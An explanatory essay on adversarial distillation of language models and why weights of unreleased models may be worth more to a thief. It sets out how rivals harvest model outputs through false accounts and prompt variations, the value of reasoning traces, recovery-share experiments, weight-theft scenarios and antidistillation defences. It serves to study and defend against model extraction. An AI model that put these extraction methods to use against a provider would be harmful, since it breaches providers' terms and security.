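# Why unreleased AI models cannot be distilled, and what that makes their weights worth to a thief

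## The argument that theft pays most before release

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Its developer sets them through training, in which the model predicts the next piece of a text and a program compares the prediction with the actual text, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. After many rounds of this, and further training on good answers and hard problems, the model can write software or work through a proof. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, according to *Edition 15* of Patience's newsletter on the AI industry (2026). The weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, retrain it or pass it on without the developer's permission.

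Most developers of the strongest models therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell answers. A customer sends a prompt through an API (application programming interface), the developer's machines run the model, and the customer gets text back. Carlini and colleagues (2024) studied how much an adversary can learn by querying a model whose weights are secret. Many American developers also hide the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, from customers, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

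To distil a model, the teacher, is to train another model, the student, on its outputs. The word had a narrower meaning when Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its technical sense in 2015. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) that might come next, and in the 2015 method the student has to match all of these probabilities. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word and q(w) the student's, training minimises −Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over the entire vocabulary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers cannot do this, because the API does not show them the probabilities they would need. Today's student instead trains on the one word y that the teacher produced at each step, minimising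 −log q(y). Lambert thinks "synthetic data" would be the better name for this.

Suppose that after "the patient has a fever and a" the teacher gives "cough" 60%, "rash" 30% and everything else 10%. A student trained the 2015 way gets all of these probabilities from one example. A student trained on text gets only one word, such as "cough", and needs many samples of the same sentence to learn the proportions. If the teacher's words are fair draws from its probabilities, the average of −log q(y) over many samples approaches the 2015 sum. Training on text therefore has the same target, but it is slower and the student's developer pays for every sample.

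Much distillation is ordinary business. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers corporate customers tools to do the same. Distillation becomes adversarial when a competitor does it through access that the provider forbids, for instance with false accounts or through resellers. (CNAS reserves the term for developers tied to a foreign adversary, but the technique is the same.) Security researchers also speak of model extraction, which RAND's *Model Extraction*, an entry in a security guide, defines as copying a deployed model's functionality by querying it systematically. The case for stealing weights early depends on the word "deployed", because outsiders cannot query a model that has not been released.

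### From training to open weights

A model can be finished and useful long before any outsider can query it. During training, only the developer's own staff have access to it. The developer then uses it internally for its own coding, research and data work. Lambert notes in Interconnects that the leading companies have models for internal use only, which generate training data for other models. A model counts as unreleased here at both stages, because only its developer uses it.

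Developers sometimes announce a model without releasing it. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 with the top score on a widely watched benchmark index, but Mowshowitz (2026) told readers of *AI #192* that they could not use it. Rivals then know how good the model is but have none of its outputs to train on.

In a limited preview, the developer gives access only to a short list of organisations, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. General access opens the model to anyone who pays, and rivals can start distilling it very quickly. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says that it released a new model while the Chinese developer MiniMax was distilling an older one, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

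A few models go further and become open-weight, so anyone may download them and nobody needs to steal them. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open three days after releasing a stronger model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it kept private.

Many models never reach general release. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 was still restricted to vetted partners, while the US government had lifted its export controls on Fable 5, the version with more safety guardrails, according to a column in Business Standard, *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. The public may also get a different model from the one staff use, since Anthropic has said it will curtail Mythos's hacking abilities before any general release. The wait may grow longer. Axios reported in November 2026, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their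 most capable internal models can be safely released, and that some of the debate is about keeping future models in-house permanently. But closing off the newest models would probably destroy the companies' API revenue, according to Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*.

### The four steps

The argument itself is short.

1. Rivals can learn from a released model's answers.
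2. Because they can, the model's weights add less to what a rival could have anyway.
3. An unreleased model gives outsiders no answers to learn from.
4. So before release only the weights carry the capability to an outsider, and a thief gains most by taking them then.

The argument depends on three factual claims: that rivals can learn from a model's answers, that this makes its weights worth less to them, and that an unreleased model gives nothing away. Experiments, company disclosures and leaks bear on all three. There is no separate evidence for the conclusion that theft pays most before release, and its importance depends on how large the effects are. Release lowers the weights' value to a rival only slightly if a student model closes a tenth of the gap to its teacher by training on the teacher's answers, but greatly if it closes nine tenths.

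The argument compares the same weights on two dates. It concerns the pre-release premium, which is how much more a thief gains by taking the weights before release than by taking them on release day. This is separate from a simpler reason for stealing early. A developer's strongest model is often one it has not released, so even if distillation did not exist, a thief might prefer unreleased weights just because they are better.

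Stolen weights keep some of their value after the model's release, because release does not give rivals control over the model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its safety measures and then use it for surveillance or weapons work. A provider can refuse such requests or close the account as long as the model runs on its own machines.

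### Who has made the case

Banerjee also comes closest to stating the conclusion, in a blog post that he says he wrote in a hurry. He sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research, and thinks it may be less valuable to steal otherwise. His example is a hypothetical GPT-8 that OpenAI uses internally and that makes its research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could run it in its own laboratories and get the same speedup. He also doubts the value of selling stolen weights to other states. If open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months, he argues, frontier weights are not worth much more than weights anyone can download for free.

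A thief who steals the weights before release gains a research tool that nobody outside the developer has. After release, a rival could pay for much of the same help through the API, if the provider allowed it or the rival got around a ban. Release can therefore reduce the value of stolen weights both by letting rivals distill the model and by letting them use it, so the weights might be worth more before release even if distillation worked badly.

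In the best-known story about such a theft, the stolen model is also valuable because it speeds up research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its models to automate its own AI research. With a model called Agent-1, it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. *AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1's weights. China's cyber force thinks it can manage the theft, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a stronger model that may be better guarded. They wait, and early in 2027 China steals Agent-2, which OpenBrain is still training and already using to triple the pace of its own algorithmic work.

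In the summary of *AI 2027*, China's motive for the theft is that it is falling behind in software progress. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project, places the theft at the same stage, when Agent-2 is in its final training and the leading Chinese company is more than six months behind.

The scenario supports the argument less than it seems to. OpenBrain has already put Agent-1 on sale by the time China considers stealing it, yet the scenario still treats its weights as worth stealing. China waits for Agent-2 because Agent-2 is better. Nobody in the passage reasons that Agent-1 has lost value because outsiders can now copy its answers. The story's forecast of where a thief would strike fits the argument, but the story is fiction, and its writers chose the date of the theft.

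The idea that states might try to steal models is less speculative. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing named nation-states, state-sponsored actors and its own insiders among those who could get at its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The clearest statement of the claim that withheld models cannot be distilled came from China, a few days after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Founder Park, a technology outlet for entrepreneurs, argued that the industry had grown used to companies selling their best models to everyone, and that this could end. Trailing companies would then be unable to distil the flagship models, and would struggle even to learn how those models work or solve problems. Founder Park also expected AI companies to become more secretive internally to prevent leaks. ChinaTalk's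 *Claude Mythos* includes a translation of the passage. Founder Park was writing about business and did not say that stealing weights becomes more attractive, though that is an obvious inference once distillation is impossible. It was also unsure that companies would stop selling their best models, since they may need to keep offering them to build momentum and earn money.

An article in The Economist that April, *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), made the same point from the developers' side. It listed three gains from restricted release: locked-up models are harder to steal, overstretched computers get some relief, and developers gain more power over the firms that build products on their models. The stealing it described was distillation, and it advised denying access to anyone who might attempt it. Denying access does not protect the weights, which sit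 on the same servers whether the API is open or shut. A Bloomberg report, summarised in Ukrainian as iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, likewise suggested that holding Mythos back might help against Chinese distillers. Neither publication had evidence yet that it would, and the columnist in Business Standard thought it a fairly stringent assumption that a restricted technology will neither leak nor be copied.

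CNAS worries about the opposite problem. American companies have spent heavily on cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect their weights, but distillation bypasses these protections because the distiller never needs the weights. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations went further in Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, saying that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best American models. That is not literally true, because a thief who copies the weights has the teacher model itself, while a distiller has a student that resembles the teacher to some degree, mostly on the kinds of task the distiller asked about.

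The better distillation works, the more CNAS has to fear from released models and the less a thief gains by stealing their weights. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to what the Chinese companies have achieved. If he is right, stolen weights would keep much of their value after a model's release.

Defences against distillation have the same effect. In October 2026 Anthropic reported early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest from its models (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The figure is the company's own, and a fall in harvested data may not mean an equal fall in the capability distillers gain. But if it holds up, rivals can learn much less from a released Claude model's answers than they could before the defences, so Claude's weights lose less of their worth on release day. A company that guards its API well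 therefore has more reason to guard the weights of models it has already released.

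## How a released model's answers become a rival's training data

How much a rival learns from a released model's answers depends on how it uses them. OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies run "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distil American models, a phrase Yusuf Mahmood quoted in written testimony to the same committee. These stages resemble those of any developer's training, except that a stronger model does part of the work.

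A rival needs its own model to distil into. It can download an open-weight model or pre-train one on a vast collection of text, much of it from the public internet. The rival then post-trains the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems and a program rewards the successful attempts. CNAS lists four things a teacher model can supply during training: new training examples, step-by-step reasoning, cleaner data, and grades for the student model's attempts.

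### Choosing the prompts

Every example in a fine-tuning set starts with a prompt, and good prompts are scarce. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that such sets contain around a million prompts. He adds that getting them is now often the hardest part, especially when each one needs an environment where the student model can later practise the task.

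Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, measured what prompts are worth. They work at NVIDIA, and they trained an open-weight model with 7 billion weights on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights, and therefore whose reasoning, are public. They built seven training sets, from 36,000 examples up to 2.2 million, and fitted the student's average score on maths and coding tests to a formula:

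score = a·log₂(number of prompts) + b·log₂(answers per prompt) + c

With both quantities on the same scale, a was 4.8 and b was 2.6, so new prompts counted for nearly twice as much as further answers to old ones. The ratio is rough, because a formula with three coefficients was fitted to only seven data points. The researchers also threw out many easy prompts, which they identified by the length of the teacher's answers, since harder questions tend to get longer answers. A large part of their collection had drawn answers of around 2,000 tokens or less. They ended up with 247,000 maths prompts and 136,000 coding prompts.

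A teacher model can write training questions as well as answers. According to Anthropic, the distillers it caught wanted either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Each prompt looked ordinary by itself, but the distillers gave themselves away by sending variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. The student model improves mostly at what the rival asks about, so a rival that could lose access at any moment has good reason to ask about its own model's weak spots.

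### What comes back, and what stays hidden

The API returns text without the probabilities that the 2015 method needs. A developer distilling its own model has those probabilities and can even train the student on the teacher's internal activations, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in a brief on adversarial distillation. Even if the API returned the probabilities, a rival often couldn't apply the method directly, because that requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and rivals often have their own vocabularies.

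Whether the text includes the teacher's reasoning matters more in practice. The answer to a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that developers often use to test models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A student trained on only the question and "204" has almost nothing to imitate and no example of how to reach the answer. With the chain of thought, it has thousands of tokens to imitate, including the teacher's failed attempts and checks. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

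A modest amount of reasoning data was enough to turn DeepSeek's base model into a competent reasoner. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of which were reasoning written by an earlier version of its own model. The fine-tuning took a negligible amount of computing. Epoch AI sees this as a reason for companies such as OpenAI to keep their models' reasoning secret.

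Google let Gemini users see the model's reasoning at first but soon stopped, and Lambert suggests in Interconnects that the reason was probably fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of obtaining its hidden reasoning, Anthropic has reported attempts to reconstruct Claude's, and CNAS considers American systems still vulnerable. Hiding it also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes that developers rewrite the reasoning so that readers keep the information but a model trained on it learns less. Testing this means training the same models on the original and the rewritten reasoning and comparing the results.

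A thief who runs a stolen model can read everything it writes, including the reasoning its developer hides from users. Releasing the model therefore does not give away that part of its value, to the extent that the hiding works.

### Filtering and fine-tuning

Raw answers make poor training data because some are wrong and many are alike. A simple program can discard wrong answers to problems with known solutions and code that fails its tests. A strong model can clean the rest by finding duplicates, junk and subtle errors in chains of thought. Lambert says in Interconnects that most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to refine data it already has into a few good training tokens.

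Fine-tuning then adjusts the student's weights to make the surviving text more probable, token by token. The student picks up the teacher's phrasing along with its methods, which is how Lambert explains Chinese models that call themselves Claude. Liu and colleagues found that training on the same set repeatedly improved the student up to about the fifth pass. When they kept the number of prompts about the same and collected more answers to each, the student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

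A stronger teacher does not always make a better student. Lambert writes that the teams behind the leading fully open recipes have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model. Researchers have also seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse. Working out how to fit new answers into a training recipe takes research and time. Lambert thinks that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, two strong Chinese open-weight models, probably came too early to have learned anything from Anthropic's Fable 5. Because rivals need time after a model's release to make use of its answers, the value of its weights need not drop much on release day.

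### How much text the distillers collected

Anthropic counted the exchanges that three Chinese companies had with Claude through false accounts, but not the tokens. Lambert estimated those in Interconnects by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million make 16.4 million, and

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

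which he rounds to 150 to 400 billion. For comparison he offers the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open model from his own institute, which had 20 billion tokens. The usual figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 6.4 billion, which Epoch AI reached by multiplying the 800,000 examples by an assumed 8,000 tokens each.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 each | Compared with Olmo 3's set | Compared with DeepSeek-R1's set |
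|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.1 to 0.2 times | 0.2 to 0.6 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 times | 5 to 13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 times | 20 to 51 times |

Split equally, the text taken would give each of the three companies roughly 8 to 21 times as much as DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set held, so CNAS overstates when it says each share would exceed that set by orders of magnitude. The real split was far from equal, and DeepSeek itself took less text than the set held. MiniMax's share is large by any standard, and Lambert thinks the total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

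These multiples probably overstate how much usable training data the distillers collected. They compare raw exchanges with finished training sets, from which the developers had already removed the bad examples. In a long coding session, each request also typically includes the conversation so far, so the same text may be counted many times. On the other hand, Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected on its own models. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since 2024. That figure is too vague to help much, since it is consistent with Lambert's estimate and with one a hundred times smaller.

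### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text teaches the student to write like the teacher. But the student's developer cannot buy the main ingredient of reinforcement learning through an API.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and a program checks each one and gives it a reward r. The training then computes how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

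A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes the tokens of attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Count only whether the answer is right, with a reward of 1 or 0, and suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The model shifts towards whatever it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 fail, every attempt sits exactly at the mean and the question teaches nothing.

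The procedure corrects the student's own habits, so it needs samples of those habits. The teacher's solutions don't contain the mistakes the student tends to make, and the developer can't easily adapt the teacher's text to serve instead. In principle, it could weight each of the teacher's attempts by the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's, but the API hides the teacher's probabilities. Even with those probabilities, the method would be useless for long texts. If the student's probability for each token were on average 1% below the teacher's, the weight for a 5,000-token attempt would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²², so the attempt would have almost no effect.

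So the student has to generate its attempts on its developer's own computers, and according to Lambert in Interconnects, this generation takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts. At Epoch AI's estimate of 4,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 21 billion tokens. Epoch AI put the total at 2 trillion, but it had to guess the batch sizes, which DeepSeek disclosed later. Companies have scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal since then.

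A teacher can still help here as a grader. CNAS points out that checking 1 + 2 = 3 takes no intelligence, but judging whether a model has converted an entire codebase to another programming language without breaking anything takes a lot. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against written criteria. Lambert doubts that this mattered much, because graders are messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use at that scale. The scale of DeepSeek's use supports him in this case, since even if each of its 150,000 exchanges had graded one attempt, they would have covered under 3% of the attempts in R1-Zero's training.

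### Whether a better start lasts

DeepSeek also supplied the best evidence that a student can manage without a teacher's reasoning. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without fine-tuning it first, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which was fine-tuned, scored 79.8%. R1-Zero beat R1 on a test of graduate-level science, 75.8% to 71.5%, but it was worse at competitive programming, and its answers were hard to read and tended to mix languages. Those weaknesses are largely why DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand fine-tuning examples. The first version trained on them scored 59.0% on the AIME, below R1-Zero, and later rounds of training recovered the loss.

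R1-Zero was not fully independent. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately train the base model on synthetic data, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports in an appendix that some web pages in the pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. According to the same appendix, the large amount of reasoning in the pre-training data gave the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Once a released model's answers are on the open web, rivals can train on them without prompting the model.

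CNAS argues that a model that has learned from a strong teacher gains more from every later step. It can solve more of the problems it is given in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder examples and develops better strategies. The improved model then writes better training data for the next generation. If that is right, a small advantage from distillation should grow.

Liu and colleagues ran an approximate test of this. They fine-tuned two students on DeepSeek-R1's answers, one on a much larger set than the other, then gave both the same reinforcement learning on maths problems. The better student started 6.6 points ahead on the 2024 AIME and finished 1.6 points ahead. Its lead survived, as CNAS would predict, but shrank by three quarters, whereas CNAS's argument implies it should have grown. The remaining gap is also small, since the researchers put the random variation in a single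 score at about 0.7 points. Both students learned from the same teacher, so the test only compares more distillation with less, and the better student may have been close to the best score a model of its size can reach.

Other NVIDIA work supports this. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), even fairly short reinforcement learning matched or beat heavy fine-tuning in every area tested. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) claims that reinforcement learning can achieve better results than distillation, because its 14-billion-weight model beat specialised distilled models in maths and coding. But its 7-billion-weight model, which had started from a distilled model, did worse in maths than a purely distilled rival, so distillation can still work better at small sizes.

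Borrowed examples probably help a student model most when it does badly without them. If it solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries, only 1.6% of 16-attempt groups contain a success, and nearly all the computing is wasted. If borrowed examples raise the rate to one in ten, 81% of the groups contain a success. A base model that already solved 15.6% of AIME problems hardly needed the help. Lambert similarly thinks first examples from a frontier model are likely to be very useful in fields new to a model, such as the physics covered by a benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. He still expects distillation to keep losing importance as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. That trend may not extend to work such as writing, for which *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to build.

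### When the teacher cannot be queried

A rival can still carry out parts of this pipeline when the strongest model is used only by its developer. Reinforcement learning is almost unaffected, because the student model always generated its own attempts. Most of the filtering still works too, because a released or open-weight model can find duplicates and junk well enough. The rival can also keep writing prompts, but it has to guess which ones would bring out the unreleased model's particular strengths, unless the developer has published test scores that show what those strengths are.

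When a developer doesn't release a model, a rival loses access to the model's answers, the reasoning behind them, and the copies that would have spread across the web. The rival can use the best released model instead, and if Lambert is right that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, it may lose little in areas where the released model is already good. The loss is serious for problems that only the unreleased model can solve. On those problems, the rival's student model still succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts, and no available grader can reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one.

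Someone who steals the weights gets back everything in that list, and also gets the model's probabilities for text that a student model writes, which API customers never had. Those probabilities are needed for on-policy distillation, a technique that Lambert says post-training is coming to depend on more. The student writes its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so the student gets a correction at every step instead of one reward at the end. This gets around the main limit on learning from a teacher's text, but for a closed model only someone who holds the weights is sure to have the probabilities it requires.

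## Experiments on how much a student recovers from its teacher

How much a model's weights lose in value at release depends on how much of the teacher's ability a student can pick up. Researchers can measure this by giving the same test to the teacher and to the student, before and after distillation. The recovery share is the part of the gap that distillation closes:

recovery share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

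If a student scores 20% before distillation and 50% after it, and its teacher scores 80%, the student has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so its recovery share is 50%. At 100% the student has caught up with its teacher, and a negative share means that the training made it worse. The share applies to only one test, so a student can recover most of its teacher's skill at school arithmetic but very little at competition maths.

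### Before and after reasoning data

The best-known early experiment, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained a model with 13 billion weights to imitate commercial models. Increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens hardly changed the student's scores on general knowledge, coding and grade-school maths. The paper concluded that imitation mostly passes on a teacher's style and tone, and does little for reasoning.

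That is a poor guide to distillation today, because the amounts were tiny. Lambert's lowest estimate of what Moonshot and MiniMax took from Claude is about a thousand times larger. The commercial models of 2023 also wrote short answers with little reasoning for a student to imitate.

In 2025 DeepSeek used R1, which has 671 billion weights, to teach six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights (Modular, *LLM distillation*). These students learned by imitating text, as in 2023, but the text now included R1's reasoning steps. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that students of reasoning models can do well in maths and coding at a fraction of the usual training cost.

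CNAS cites Epoch AI for "limited measurements" of publicly available distilled models, which found meaningful improvements on specific benchmarks, but CNAS doesn't say how large the improvements were. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses distillation, inventing better methods, and copying the leaders' methods as ways for developers with little computing power to get more out of it. Epoch AI thinks that only inventing better methods could take such a developer past the frontier, and that copying and distillation mainly help it catch up.

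### What commercial models taught a small student

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report figures for closed models. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, and the teachers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They trained the student on roughly 5,000 problems for each of two tests, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and averaged the results over three runs.

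The paper omits the commercial teachers' scores, so the table gives only a minimum for those recovery shares, calculated as if each teacher got every problem right. The paper includes scores for an open teacher, the 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

| Test | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher's score | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.76% | 54.78% | not published | at least 54% |
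| GSM8K | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76% | 53.57% | not published | at least 53% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76% | 51.75% | not published | at least 51% |
| GSM8K | open 7B model | 0.76% | about 57% | 87.22% | about 65% |
| MATH | GPT-5.4 mini | 1.01% | 14.83% | not published | at least 14% |
| MATH | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01% | 16.33% | not published | at least 15% |
| MATH | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.01% | 12.09% | not published | at least 11% |
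| MATH | open 7B model | 1.01% | 15.17% | 61.78% | about 23% |

The minimums are probably close to the true values. For example, if GPT-5.4 mini scored 95% on GSM8K, its share on that benchmark would be 57% instead of 54%.

Allouah and colleagues also trained the student on questions and final answers without reasoning. It scored 3.43% on GSM8K and 11.25% on MATH. Reasoning from the commercial models therefore added about 50 points on GSM8K, but only 1 to 5 points on MATH.

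The most likely explanation is that the two tests require different things from a small model. One GSM8K problem describes a plane with 12 rows of eight seats, says passengers may use only three quarters of the seats, and asks how many stay empty. A model with 3 billion weights can do each of these sums but has to learn to write them down in order, which a few thousand examples can teach it. Competition problems need algebra, geometry and number theory that the student may never have mastered, and 5,000 worked solutions can't teach all of it.

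The length of the reasoning probably matters too. Allouah and colleagues capped the open teacher's output at 1,024 tokens, and its answer to the airline question apparently hit that limit while the teacher was still repeating its result. On a competition problem, the teacher would often hit the limit before reaching the solution.

The student's low starting scores exaggerate its gains. Training on final answers alone, which contain no method, raised the MATH score elevenfold. The untrained student probably failed partly because it didn't put its answers in the expected form, which any teacher could have fixed. A rival's model starts far more capable and has no such easy gains left, so the MATH rows are the better guide to what it could learn from a frontier model.

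Most providers show customers at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Allouah and colleagues found that a student learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still recovered a nontrivial amount. It generally learned even less from final answers alone. On GSM8K, the open model was also a slightly better teacher than all three commercial models. The experiment can't show why, but the open model's fully visible reasoning may have mattered more than the commercial models' greater ability.

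### When the student cannot follow

A correct solution is of little use to a student that can't follow it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Imitation* by giving students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution to finish, using 1,000 solutions and allowing 12 attempts at each. A student with 0.6 billion weights finished correctly 71.0% of the time, one with 1.7 billion 85.5%, and one with 4 billion 91.9%. Most of the improvement came from solutions that the smallest model often failed to finish correctly, where success rose from 48% to 85%.

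Small models could handle these solutions, so a student with hundreds of billions of weights would presumably have no trouble with them. But the mismatch could return on problems at the edge of what the best models can do, where even a very large student may be unable to follow its teacher's argument.

Li and colleagues also trained students to match their teachers' full probabilities, as a thief who held the weights could. Each teacher was one size larger than its student. The smallest student gained 4.3 points on olympiad maths problems and 3.7 points on a coding test. The 4-billion-weight student gained nothing in maths and 1.8 points in coding. The 8-billion-weight student lost a point in maths and gained 0.6 in coding, which is one problem out of 164. If the results were similar for large models, a thief would gain little from the probabilities.

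But the experiment was small, and each student trained on fixed solutions instead of its own attempts. Developers who distil their own models by training the student on its own attempts report much better results. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained its flagship, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers, which graded the student's attempts token by token. It also cites the report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which a similar method gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing. These results come from the companies that built the models, but they matter more here than the small experiment because a thief with enough computers could use a stolen model in the same way.

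### When distillation makes the student worse

Distillation can also make a student less accurate. Earlier studies of mismatched teachers and students compared the students only with one another, after distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) also compared them with their own scores before distillation. Its students were Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Most of them lost accuracy on five maths tests after distillation. Where the teacher was stronger than the student, that loss is a negative recovery share.

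Kajitsuka and colleagues don't know what caused the drop. The students may have forgotten earlier skills, or the teacher's reasoning may have been worse than the material Alibaba had trained them on. A rival's model is more like these students than like a Llama model that starts at 1%. A company would notice the drop and discard the result, so distillation would do no lasting harm, but the company can't assume that a stronger model's answers will improve its own model.

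Distillation worked much better on tasks where the teachers were far ahead of the students. Kajitsuka and colleagues picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led by more than 30 points on average. Students improved consistently on 11 of the 15 in a comparison of a 14-billion-weight teacher with a 72-billion-weight one, and on 10 in a comparison of a teacher that wrote short reasoning with one that wrote long reasoning.

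### The strongest teacher and the best teacher

The evidence is mixed on whether a better model makes a better teacher. Eight of the 11 tasks comparing the two sizes showed some sign that the weaker teacher suited the smallest students better, as did two of the 10 comparing short and long reasoning. But when the teachers differed greatly in accuracy, students of the stronger one did as well or better. Kajitsuka and colleagues traced most of this advantage to the stronger teacher solving more of the training problems, which gave its students more correct examples. The reasoning in each example mattered less. They ran most of the experiments only once, on small sets of test questions, so results on single tasks could be partly luck.

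Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the stronger teacher worked better when the gap between teachers was wide. This seems at odds with the trouble that two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had using the strongest models as teachers. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. Both findings can be right, because a team choosing among several excellent models may face only a narrow gap.

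The further an unreleased model is ahead of the best released one, the more correct examples only it can supply, and the larger the premium on its weights before release.

### Answers that teach less

A provider can try to reduce how much a student recovers by changing what its model returns. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning before users saw it. The students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's own accuracy rose because the second model corrected some of its mistakes. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, and the two countermeasures that Ma and colleagues tried for the distiller made the students perform worse.

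The result looks weaker after Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had published. The median length of the reasoning had fallen from 240 words to two, and 71.7% of the rewritten examples had five words or fewer, so on this test the defence worked mostly by deleting the reasoning. One student's score fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, not far above the 3.43% that the same kind of student reached with final answers alone. Paying customers who wanted to check the model's working would lose it too. The teacher's accuracy score doesn't reflect that loss because it counts only final answers.

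Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead changes the teacher's choice of words as it writes, so that a student learns less from them. In the original tests, it cut student accuracy by around 40% and teacher accuracy by about 20%. Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models, problems and training, but with more realistic assumptions about what a distiller can do. Earlier evaluations had assumed that a distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. In some of the new tests, student accuracy fell by only a few percent.

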